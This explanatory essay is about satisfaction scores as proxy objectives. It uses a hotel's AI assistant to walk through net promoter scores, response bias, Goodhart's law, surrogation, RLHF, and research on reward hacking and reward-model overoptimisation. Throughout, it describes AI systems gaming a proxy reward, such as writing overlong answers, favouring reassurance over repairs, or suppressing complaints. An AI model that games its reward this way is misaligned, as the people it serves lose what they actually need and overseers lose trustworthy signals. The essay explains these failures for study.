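# Satisfaction scores as proxy objectives: when a system manages complaints instead of meeting needs

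## What does a satisfaction score measure?

A satisfaction score is a number an organisation calculates from what the people it serves report about it. Hotels average their guests' ratings, hospitals survey patients after discharge, shopping platforms publish star ratings, and AI companies count how often users press a thumbs-up button. Each score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure, in this case that people get what they need. Once an organisation bases its decisions on the score, raising it can become a different task from meeting people's needs, and a hotel or a chatbot can get good at one while doing the other badly.

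A hotel might let guests use their phones to reach an automated assistant, a language model (an AI system that generates text) that answers requests, books taxis and handles complaints. At check-out, the hotel asks guests to rate their stay from 0 to 10, and the assistant's developer uses a training algorithm to keep adjusting the assistant so that the average rating goes up. The algorithm is the optimiser, the term for whatever does the adjusting. In an older hotel, the optimiser could be a manager with a bonus tied to the rating.

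### How the scores work

The simplest score is a survey average. Suppose ten guests give ratings of 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 7, 6, 3 and 0. These add up to 71, so the average is 7.1.

The net promoter score uses the same scale for a different question: how likely the customer is to recommend the company to a friend. Customers who answer 9 or 10 count as promoters, those who answer 7 or 8 as passives, and those who answer 6 or less as detractors. Then:

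net promoter score = percentage of promoters − percentage of detractors

If the ten marks above were answers to that question, the hotel would have five promoters, two passives and three detractors, for a score of 50 − 30 = 20 on a scale from −100 to 100.

Because the net promoter score groups ratings into bands, a large improvement for one guest can change it less than a small improvement for another. Suppose better handling of a terrible night had raised one guest's rating from 0 to 6. The average would rise from 7.1 to 7.7, but the net promoter score would stay at 20, because 0 and 6 both count as detractors. Raising another guest's rating from 8 to 9 would add only a tenth of a point to the average but ten points to the net promoter score. The formula therefore gives a hotel that wants a higher net promoter score a reason to focus on guests who are nearly delighted and neglect the one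 who had a terrible night, even if nobody cheats.

Some indices combine several questions. The American Customer Satisfaction Index is based on interviews with about 350,000 customers a year. Customers rate, on a scale of 1 to 10, how satisfied they are overall, how the product or service compared with their expectations, and how close it came to their ideal. The score is a weighted average of the three ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

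A star rating is also usually an average, on a scale of one to five, which a platform shows to future customers. Thumbs ratings are cruder, and the approval rate is the number of thumbs-up divided by the total number of thumbs. If the assistant holds 1,000 conversations and collects 30 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, its approval rate is 75%, which excludes the other 960 conversations.

### Who answers

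Most people don't answer satisfaction surveys, just as most users don't click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In 2012 the organisation behind the American Customer Satisfaction Index put response rates at around 10% for paper surveys and between 5% and 15% for electronic ones. Low response rates can make a score misleading, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

The same hotel stays can produce different average scores, depending on who is surveyed and who replies. Suppose 100 guests check out, of whom 80 would give a 9 and 20 would give a 3. If everyone replies, the average is 7.8. If 10% of the satisfied guests and 40% of the unhappy ones reply, the hotel collects eight 9s and eight 3s, and the average is 6.0. If the hotel sends the survey only to the 80 satisfied guests, the average is 9.0.

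Companies do use the last method. *Net Promoter 3.0*, a Harvard Business Review article co-written by the score's inventor, the consultant Fred Reichheld, cites a firm that would "never send surveys to customers whose claim was denied" as an example of manipulation. The article also criticizes companies for reporting their net promoter scores to investors without saying which customers they surveyed, how many, and what share replied. Without those details, a reader cannot tell a 9.0 of the kind above from a 9.0 given to a hotel where everybody slept well.

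### Need, service, feeling and report

Even a full set of answers would be hard to interpret, because people use the word "satisfaction" loosely for several things that can differ. For example, a guest arrives the night before a job interview and needs a night's sleep. The hotel gives her a room that its records list as quiet, but the room is above a loading dock where vans arrive at five in the morning. At breakfast she feels tired but somewhat grateful, since the assistant apologised at once and sent up coffee. She gives a score of 8 on a form that appears while she is looking for her taxi.

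Of these, only the 8 reaches the hotel's database. The assistant's developer has to infer the rest, and every step of the inference can fail.

A person's need is what they came for and would still want if they knew all the relevant facts. Someone who doesn't know those facts can sincerely give a high score even though their need wasn't met. For example, if the assistant books a guest's taxi for half past eight, she may well be happy with the booking when she fills in the form, not knowing that roadworks will make her late. If she had known, she would have wanted an earlier taxi.

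The service delivered is easier to measure, because an inspector could check most of it, including the room, its temperature and the time of arrival. But guests rate how they feel about the service, and two people can feel quite differently about the same room, partly because they expected different things. The theory of satisfaction as performance measured against expectation starts from this observation.

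The rating a customer reports can also differ from what the customer feels. Reichheld and his co-authors describe employees who plead ("I'll lose my job if you don't rate me a 10") and garages that offer free oil changes in return for a 10. Neither tactic changes the service, and the first probably leaves the customer feeling slightly worse. Ratings also vary when no one tries to influence them. When researchers re-interviewed one firm's clients, with no service in between, only half gave the same rating as before. Unusually low or high ratings tended to move toward the middle, as one would expect if a good part of an extreme rating is noise.

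### Why organisations use it anyway

The score is still worth collecting. It costs little, arrives within hours, and lets a chain compare forty hotels that differ in almost every other respect. It also comes from the guest, the only person who knows whether she slept. A hotel that stopped asking guests would have only its staff's opinion of their own work.

Company accounts can't replace satisfaction scores because, as Harvard Business Review points out, they record what customers paid, not whether the company improved their lives. According to the article, two-thirds of the Fortune 1000 (the thousand largest US companies by revenue) use the net promoter system. Researchers have disputed whether its question predicts growth any better than a plain question about satisfaction, but either can give a manager a rough idea of how guests are doing.

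Problems start when a satisfaction score has consequences. In 2003, when the net promoter score was new, managers were advised that the message "get more promoters and fewer detractors" would motivate staff, especially when combined with incentives. The later article reverses this position. It blames inexperienced practitioners for linking the score to frontline employees' bonuses, which it says led employees to care more about their scores than about learning to serve customers better. This result fits a pattern that economists and social scientists had described in the 1970s.

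### Goodhart's law

The pattern is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who recounts its origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to measure the money supply, and each country tended to choose the one whose relationship with national income had been steadiest. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property bust might explain some general weakening, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

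At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The paper appears in a later collection, *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984).

Goodhart's account contains two mechanisms, and people usually remember only the first, in which the people held to a target change their behaviour to meet it. In the second, the authorities who set the target want to show that they have met it, so they may adjust their own conduct or choose not to intervene when they notice somebody manipulating the result. In the hotel, the first mechanism applies to the assistant and the second to the manager, who promised the owners better ratings and now has little reason to look closely at how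 the ratings improved.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a broader version at about the same time. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains in test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell also worried about satisfaction surveys. If governments used opinion surveys to judge local services, he expected something like ballot-box stuffing, as well as campaigns to make residents answer in a particular way, much as the employee who pleads for a 10 does on a smaller scale.

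Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B." The title fits the hotel, which hopes for rested guests but rewards high scores.

Most people now quote Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", but Goodhart did not write that sentence. *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, locates it on page 308 of *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), a paper on the inspection of British universities. In that paper, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern argued that audit does more than monitor and takes on a life of its own. She was taking up an idea from Hoskin (1996), who wrote in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and regarded this as the inevitable companion of modern accountability.

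Later versions of Goodhart's law are stronger than the original. Goodhart said that regularities *tend* to collapse under pressure, while Strathern left out "tend" and wrote that the measure ceases to be good. Parker and colleagues define the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, even without a target. The mildest version, that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target, is the safest to apply to satisfaction scores. A target can still work as intended, as when a hotel fixes its boiler because guests marked it down for cold showers, and its scores then rise. Goodhart had a few years of monetary data and Campbell called his own evidence mostly anecdotal, so neither could say how much pressure a given measure can withstand. Later formal work on proxies addresses that question.

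### When the score replaces the goal

Goodhart's law can apply to honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. The garage that trades oil changes for 10s knows that a high score isn't the same as a satisfied customer, but a manager can confuse the two in good faith. Accounting researchers call this surrogation, in which the measure replaces, in the manager's mind, what it was meant to represent. A manager whose task is to improve guests' satisfaction comes to believe that the survey score *is* their satisfaction. According to Business of Government (2019), if a firm tracks progress by survey scores, employees will probably think that "the strategy is to maximize survey scores".

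The same article gives a case from the 1990s, when the US Passport Office set a target that nobody should stand in line for more than a certain number of minutes. Field offices reported meeting it. Read literally, though, the target covers only time spent standing in line, so an office could meet it by providing chairs, without issuing passports any sooner.

Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler, who coined the term surrogation, found that managers acted as if the measure were the strategy, even where maximising the measure worked against the strategy. Tying pay to the measure made this worse. But managers still did it when the incentive was removed, and even when pursuing the measure cost them money, which is hard to explain by greed alone. Paul Black and colleagues later found that showing managers a measure can be enough to cause surrogation, even when the managers know that it counts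 for no more than other measures in their pay.

For the hotel, this means that removing the rating from the bonus scheme, as Reichheld recommends, addresses only part of the problem. If the rating stays on the dashboard every morning, staff may still focus on it instead of the guests. Choi, Hecht and Tayler did find that paying managers on several measures of a strategy instead of one reduced the extra surrogation that incentives cause.

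### A thumbs-up as a training signal

The hotel's assistant learns from the same kind of scores through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. Standard RLHF has three steps.

First, the developer has the model write two or more answers to the same message, and people pick the one they prefer. For example, if a guest writes that her room is noisy, one answer might offer a different room and another a warm apology and a free breakfast. People make many thousands of these choices.

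Second, the developer trains another model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a number. In the usual set-up the difference between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's numbers. Equal numbers give a chance of 50%; a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training nudges the numbers until the predicted chances fit the choices that people actually made.

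Third, a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Developers usually subtract a penalty if the language model drifts too far from the version they started with. The reward model can score millions of answers at this stage without a person reading them, which is why developers build it.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in the app can feed the same process. The developer collects the ratings, trains a model to predict which answers will earn a thumbs-up, and uses that prediction as the reward. The guest with the interview gave an 8 to report how she felt about a service that was supposed to meet a need. The reward is a prediction of such a report, so it is one more step of inference away from whether the need was met. Problems with the ratings also carry over into the prediction. Some guests never answered, some answered in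 a hurry, and some rated a booking before its problems showed.

A training reward based on human ratings differs from a hotel survey in two ways. First, a manager who has begun to treat the survey score as the goal, a mistake called surrogation, still walks through the lobby, and a colleague can remind her what the score was for. A training algorithm has only the reward, unless the developer builds in something else. Second, the raters may be different. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from guests who stayed in the hotel, while the people who compare drafts for a developer are often hired for the work. They judge the apology and the offer of another room as writing, without having lain awake above the loading dock themselves.

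## Why does maximising the score pull it away from the need?

Hotels collect ratings because ratings are usually higher when guests' needs are better met. Goodhart's law doesn't explain why making the rating a target would weaken that link. Researchers have since found several reasons, some much worse for guests than others.

### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can only see a metric, and who keeps whatever scores above a threshold on it. In the hotel, the goal is that guests get what they need and the metric is the average rating. The metric can diverge from the goal in four ways, which often occur together.

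Regressional Goodhart needs nothing but noise. Suppose each hotel's rating equals the true quality of its stays plus a random error. A chain that picks the top-rated of its forty hotels has picked partly for quality and partly for luck, so the winner will probably be a little worse than its rating. When quality and error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the error averages zero, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the disappointment:

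expected quality above average = rating above average × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If hotels' true quality and the error in their ratings have equal variance, a hotel that scores 0.6 points above the chain's average is probably only about 0.3 points better. Every inexact metric has this problem. But the higher-rated hotel is still the better choice, and a chain that knows how noisy its ratings are can discount them, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this variant of Goodhart's law as the easiest to beat.

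Extremal Goodhart occurs when the optimiser pushes the score beyond the range in which anyone checked it. In the hotel's old records, longer replies from the assistant may have gone with better help, because a long reply contained a room number, a time and an alternative. An assistant trained hard on that pattern could end up sending guests a full page of text. Gao and colleagues saw language models do much the same, writing very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Sometimes the relationship between the score and the need changes at the extreme, as when a wind gauge under-reads in winds above its design limit. Among hotels that average between 7 and 9, a higher rating may mean better sleep. A hotel that averages 9.95 is more likely to be giving guests something in return for 10s than to be the quietest in the country.

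Both of these variants can arise when a hotel only selects, for example among managers or draft replies. Causal Goodhart arises when the hotel intervenes and so changes what the rating depends on. Normally a good night's sleep puts a guest in a good mood, which leads to a good rating. If the assistant sends every guest a glass of wine just before the form, it sets the mood directly. Ratings rise, but nobody sleeps better, and the ratings no longer show which rooms are quiet. In a more innocent case, the hotel acts on something that causes both the sleep and the ratings. An excellent night porter keeps the corridors quiet and charms the guests. If the hotel hires enough porters like him to cover every night, sleep and ratings both improve. But the remaining differences in ratings between nights now come from other things, such as the weather, so the rating has become a worse measure of how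 well guests slept.

In adversarial Goodhart, a second party with its own goals causes the trouble. If the hotel will give its taxi contract to whichever firm guests rate best in a trial month, a firm that knows this can accept only short daytime trips. Its rating will then be a poor guide to how it handles an airport run at four in the morning. Another version, the cobra effect, arises from incentives. It is named after a (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant classify cases by who acts as well as by what happens. They count an owner who deletes bad ratings as a causal case, because he manipulates his own metric, and a contractor who deletes them to earn a bonus as an adversarial one.

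### Ten hours to divide

A score can mislead badly without noise or cheating. Suppose the assistant can assign up to 10 hours of staff time a day. It spends x hours on repairs, such as fixing the boiler, and y hours on reassurance, such as apologies and follow-up messages. Both kinds of work help guests and raise ratings, with diminishing returns:

score: S = 2√x + 3√y

value to guests: V = 4√x + √y

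Ratings give reassurance more weight than it deserves, perhaps because everybody notices an apology and nobody notices a boiler that didn't break.

| How the assistant uses the hours | Repairs (x) | Reassurance (y) | Score S | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, even split | 1 | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 6 hours, even split | 3 | 3 | 8.66 | 8.66 |
| 10 hours, even split | 5 | 5 | 11.18 | 11.18 |
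| 10 hours, best for the score | 3.08 | 6.92 | 11.40 | 9.65 |
| 10 hours, best for guests | 9.41 | 0.59 | 8.44 | 13.04 |

As long as there are spare hours, the assistant can raise the score by using more of them, and each one benefits guests. A manager who compared ratings with independent inspections during this period would find that they agreed perfectly. Even if the assistant always divided its time to suit the score instead of evenly, the value would still rise from 4.31 at two hours to 9.65 at ten.

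Once all ten hours are in use, the only way to raise the score is to move time from one task to the other. Near the even split, moving time from repairs to reassurance raises the score by about 0.22 per hour and lowers the value by about 0.67 per hour. The score peaks when a little more time would raise it equally on either task. With x hours on repairs and y on reassurance, this happens when 1/√x = 1.5/√y, or y = 2.25x, which puts x at about 3.08. The score is then 2% higher than at the even split, and guests get 14% less value.

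This is a case of extremal Goodhart. S was a perfect guide to V on the even splits that the hotel had seen, but the optimiser moved to uneven ones. The allocation that is best for guests scores only 8.44, which a manager relying on ratings would mistake for a collapse in service.

The effect of maximising the score also depends on where the hotel starts. If it had been spending all ten hours on reassurance, S would be 9.49 and V only 3.16, and moving time into repairs would raise both until repairs reached 3.08 hours. With all the hours in use, S and V conflict only between 3.08 and 9.41 hours of repairs. A hotel that has badly neglected repairs can therefore pursue higher ratings for quite a while and serve its guests better as it does so.

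### Paying for one task, or leaving one out

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the human version of this problem in 1991. In their multitask model, an employee divides attention between several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. If spending time on one task makes it harder to spend time on another, a bonus for the well-measured task draws effort away from the rest. The employer may then do better paying a flat wage, if the employee will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

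If the hotel's staff earn a flat wage and split ten hours of work evenly, the value to guests is 11.18. If a bonus tied to the score leads them to split those hours to maximise the score, the value drops to 9.65. The bonus might also get them to work longer, but they would have to work about 13.4 hours before guests were as well off as under the flat wage. Whether the bonus is a mistake depends on how much extra work it leads to, which can't be calculated from the formulas for S and V.

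Leaving a task out of the score altogether is worse. If the form covered only courtesy, so that S = 3√y, the assistant would spend every hour on reassurance and V would fall to 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot maximises a proxy that counts only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score.

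They also found that the overall result becomes arbitrarily bad, whichever attributes the proxy counts, if two conditions hold. First, pushing any attribute very far must make the world either infeasible or undesirable as a whole. Diminishing returns to each attribute are typically enough for this. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Repairs in the hotel fail the second condition because the assistant can't spend less than zero hours on them, so the damage stops at 3.16. Fire safety might come closer to meeting it.

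Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. In the simulation, total value rises, levels off, and then falls below where it started. The same happens when the proxy contains any other pair of attributes. The theorem assumes that nobody revises the proxy while the system maximises it, so it doesn't cover a hotel that notices the cold showers and adds a question about them.

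### When is a proxy impossible to hack?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) investigates when a score can be safe however hard a system maximises it, so that raising the score never hurts the guest. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. In the paper's terms, a proxy is hackable if one policy scores higher on it than another but does less good. Otherwise it is unhackable.

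A simple proxy can be unhackable. Suppose a robot cleans rooms for an owner who values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2. If the proxy is the number of clean rooms, a higher score always means more value for the owner, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy gives a higher score for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

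Cases where maximising the score is safe mostly disappear when a policy can mix actions. Suppose the hotel can respond to a noise complaint by moving the guest to a quiet room, apologising or ignoring her. These responses are worth 10, 4 and 0 to her, and their average ratings are 10, 8 and 0. The order is the same, so among these three responses a higher rating never means a worse outcome. But if the hotel moves 60% of the guests who complain and ignores the rest, the average worth is 6 and the average rating is 6. If it apologises to everybody, the average worth is 4 and the average rating is 8. Apologising to everybody gets better ratings, though guests are better off on average under the mixed policy.

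This trick generalises. Mixtures of the best and worst policies cover every level in between. If the proxy and the true value place some third policy at different points on that range, as they did with the apology, some mixture falls between the two points, and the proxy and the true value rank it against the third policy in opposite ways. Skalse and colleagues proved by a longer argument that, across all policies that may randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same number. The result still holds when only policies that already score nearly as high as possible are considered. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a perfect copy. The proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends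 only on the current situation and action.

Skalse and colleagues count a proxy as hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies, including a pair no optimiser would ever come across. By that definition, practically every satisfaction score is hackable, because none ranks every possible way of running a hotel by exactly how well it meets guests' needs. But they call the definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

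*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser definition. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the hotel's current practice. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does less good than the reference policy. Leaving aside the correlation requirement, the ten-hour hotel's score is hackable if the hotel starts from the even split, because V falls from 11.18 to 9.65, but not if it starts from pure reassurance. I would want the looser test for a real hotel, since it measures whether guests end up worse off than they are now.

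### Measuring the turning point

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model can maximise a proxy before the true reward starts to fall. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model. They used its judgements on about 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller proxy reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They then optimised GPT-3-type language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

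They used two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, in units called nats. For best-of-n, the divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, so it is about 0.6 nats for the best of 4 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

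The proxy's score kept rising under optimisation, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it as d grows. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true reward would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and return to zero when d is 5. In reinforcement learning, this reduction grows more slowly, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

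Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. The researchers attribute the shortfall in α mainly to regressional Goodhart, and β mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the language model moves away from the kind of answers on which the proxy was trained. They didn't expect adversarial Goodhart because they considered the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might break down for more capable models.

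In the hotel case, the gold model corresponds to the ratings guests would give, and the proxy to the developer's prediction of those ratings. The experiment therefore measured only the gap between predicted and actual approval. The gap between approval and need is additional, and Gao and colleagues identify leaving it out as the main limitation of their work.

Later research has supported the general shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended it to methods that train a language model on human choices without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward, although a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well.

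Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed that the highest true reward optimisation can reach grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak reward. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the slow growth is better supported than the exact formula. If the peak were strictly proportional to √(log M), using 500 times as much data, the experiment's full range, would raise it by only about 40%. Here again a model supplied the preferences, and the paper leaves a test with human preferences to future work.

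### Rare but enormous errors

Developers usually try to keep a model out of the declining part of the curve by penalising KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this can work depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. They write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. Very large errors are extremely rare if the error has light tails, as in the normal distribution, but if it has heavy tails, as in financial returns, they are uncommon but keep occurring.

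With heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an enormous average reward while hardly changing its behaviour. Suppose a flaw in the reward model gives one kind of bizarre reply a reward of 10,000, while ordinary replies get about 1. An assistant that sends the bizarre reply in one conversation out of 1,000 raises its average reward by about 10, and the other 999 guests notice no difference. If the tail is heavy enough, the original model already produces such replies often enough that making them slightly more common barely increases the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that there are then policies with arbitrarily high average reward, almost no divergence from the original model, and no more true value than it has.

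If the errors are instead light-tailed, and are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a different method and finds a similar split between light and heavy tails. In its analysis, normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect, but errors with a thick enough power-law tail (a common kind of heavy tail) make the proxy and the goal negatively correlated among the top scores.

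Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, and when they searched for text with extreme rewards, they found no reward large enough to cause the catastrophe. They couldn't search every possible text, so this isn't proof. A hotel's survey is safer still in this respect, because a guest can't give more than a 10. The danger applies to the reward model trained on those ratings, because its output usually has no such limit.

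If real reward models have light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest reason the gold score fell in the 2022 experiments is that the errors weren't independent of the true value. They give an example in which the proxy is right on average for replies of every quality, but makes errors only on mediocre ones. In the example, quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy scores replies exactly, except that those between −1 and 1 get a random error with standard deviation 2. A proxy score above 5 could come from an outstanding reply, but it is over ten thousand times more likely to come from a mediocre reply with a lucky error. With independent errors, harder selection would keep raising the average quality of the winners. In this example, the average never rises above 1, the top of the mediocre range, however hard one selects.

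An assistant's apologies could plausibly work like this if guests' reactions to a middling response vary more than their reactions to a solved problem, but nobody seems to have checked. A later formal treatment, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), drops the independence assumption.

### How much pressure is too much?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses results of this kind to argue that a proxy always differs somewhat from what its developer intended, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. It also argues that a strong Goodhart effect, in which more optimisation works against the developer's intentions, is plausibly the default. It therefore calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems.

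The claim about the breaking point is convincing for anyone who can see only the proxy, but the claim about the default is weaker. A score whose kind of error is unknown doesn't necessarily have the worst kind, and the theorems mostly concern what could happen, or what happens in the limit. None of them proves that a particular hotel's rating will fail under the pressure its manager or its assistant actually applies.

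Moderate optimisation often seems to help. OpenAI reports that choosing the best of 4 answers noticeably improved human ratings of WebGPT, an early question-answering model. In tasks such as summarisation, its researchers could typically use reinforcement learning to move a model about 10 nats from its starting point before the true objective began to fall. Those figures come from older models and from cases where the researchers could check the true objective, or a stand-in for it, as they went. A hotel can find its own turning point this way only if it checks, for at least some guests, whether they got what they came for.

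## How can complaints fall while the problems remain?

A hotel receives a complaint only when a guest has a problem and reports it. It can therefore cut complaints by fixing problems or by getting fewer guests to report them, and its average rating can rise either way.

### Two ways to a higher score

Suppose 1,000 guests stay at a hotel in a month, and 200 of them have a fault in their room, such as a cold shower. The hotel asks for a rating from one to five stars. Of the guests whose rooms had no fault, 20% respond, and they give 4.5 stars on average. Of the guests whose rooms had a fault, 40% respond, because they have a problem to report, and they give 2 stars on average. The hotel receives 160 ratings from the first group and 80 from the second, and the overall average is 3.67.

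The average rises to 4.05 if the hotel repairs half the faults, but to 4.22 if it repairs nothing and only 10% of the affected guests respond.

| What happens | Guests with a fault | Bad ratings received | Score | Average if everybody replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 200 | 80 | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Hotel repairs half the faults | 100 | 40 | 4.05 | 4.25 |
| No repairs, but 10% of affected guests respond | 200 | 20 | 4.22 | 4.00 |

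The second method, complaint suppression, reduces the number of recorded objections without reducing the number of problems. The hotel could match the gain from repairing half the faults just by lowering the affected guests' response rate from 40% to about 18%. Optimising for the score alone does not favour the repairs, which probably cost more.

Suppressing complaints mildly even makes the average score more accurate. If affected guests responded at the same 20% rate as other guests, the score would be 4.00, the same as in a full survey. A manager could use this to defend discouraging "unrepresentative" complaints, but the hotel would then hear about 40 faults instead of 80.

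Unhappy customers don't always reply more often, either. Chevalier, Dover and Mayzlin (2017), in *Channels of Impact*, cite research by Nosko and Tadelis suggesting that eBay buyers with bad experiences are less likely to leave feedback. In such a market, the average rating makes sellers look better than they are, even if nobody tries to suppress complaints.

### What the hotel loses

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when a firm's quality declines, its customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty delays exit and makes voice more likely. The firm can usually learn what went wrong from complaints, but when customers leave without complaining, it sees only lost sales, which might also come from a price rise or a new competitor. Hirschman also argued that the customers who care most about quality are often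 the first to leave, so the firm loses the people whose complaints would have been most useful.

If a guest sleeps badly because of the vans at the loading dock below her room and stays elsewhere next time without complaining, the hotel loses a booking but doesn't learn why. Many guests would never have come back anyway, so their dissatisfaction doesn't even reduce bookings, and the hotel can learn of it only if they complain.

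Complaints seem to be useful for improving quality. In *Does Quality Improve with Customer Voice?*, Ananthakrishnan, Sharma and Proserpio (2020) studied US hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia, taking a hotel's replies to reviews as a sign that its managers read them. They found that hotels that paid attention to reviews improved their quality, and that most of the improvement came from low-rated hotels. If so, suppressing complaints does the most damage at low-rated hotels.

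### Choosing whom to ask

The easiest way to reduce complaints is not to ask for them. The firm mentioned earlier, for example, never surveyed customers whose claims it had denied. The timing of a survey can also keep complaints out of the results, even when nobody intends to deceive.

In *Ask More, Hear Less*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied such a case on Steam, an online shop for PC games. In October 2019, Steam began asking players for a review after about three hours of play. The owner wanted to include more voices, but people who gave up on a game in the first hour never saw the request. The researchers compared reviews written just before and just after the three-hour mark, using 21.6 million reviews of 315 games. After the change, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just above the mark as just below it, and the jump in the share of positive reviews at the mark grew by 6.6 percentage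 points.

The ratings also became slower to show bad news. The researchers looked for downturns in reviews from the first two hours of play and checked whether a label with fixed boundaries, like those Steam shows to buyers, changed in response. Just above the mark, the label responded to 42% of downturns before the change but only 12% afterwards. Just below it, the label responded to more than 40% in both periods.

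This lost some information, but the extra reviews made up for most of it, so a reader who knew how the scale had shifted could have detected nearly as much as before. After the change, the overall score fell by 2.9 points when developers publicly admitted a failure, compared with 1.0 before the change. Those failures produced complaints, and the prompt had added praise without stopping anyone from complaining. A hotel that sends its survey to more of its satisfied guests can still learn from the unhappy ones if it reads their comments and doesn't just watch the average.

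Chen and colleagues also describe a study by a different Gao and co-authors (2025) of hotels that joined TripAdvisor's programme for requesting reviews. The hotels' ratings rose by 0.151 stars and the number of reviews by 34.3%, but unprompted reviews fell by 15.5% and the review text shifted from specific topics to abstract ones. A vague review such as "Lovely stay" can raise the average rating as much as a detailed one about the plumbing, but it doesn't help a manager identify what to repair.

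### Pressure on the person who rates

Even someone the hotel does ask may hold back criticism. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) found that employers did this on a large online labour market, where they rate the people they hire for remote work such as programming. The share of their ratings that were a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% over six years.

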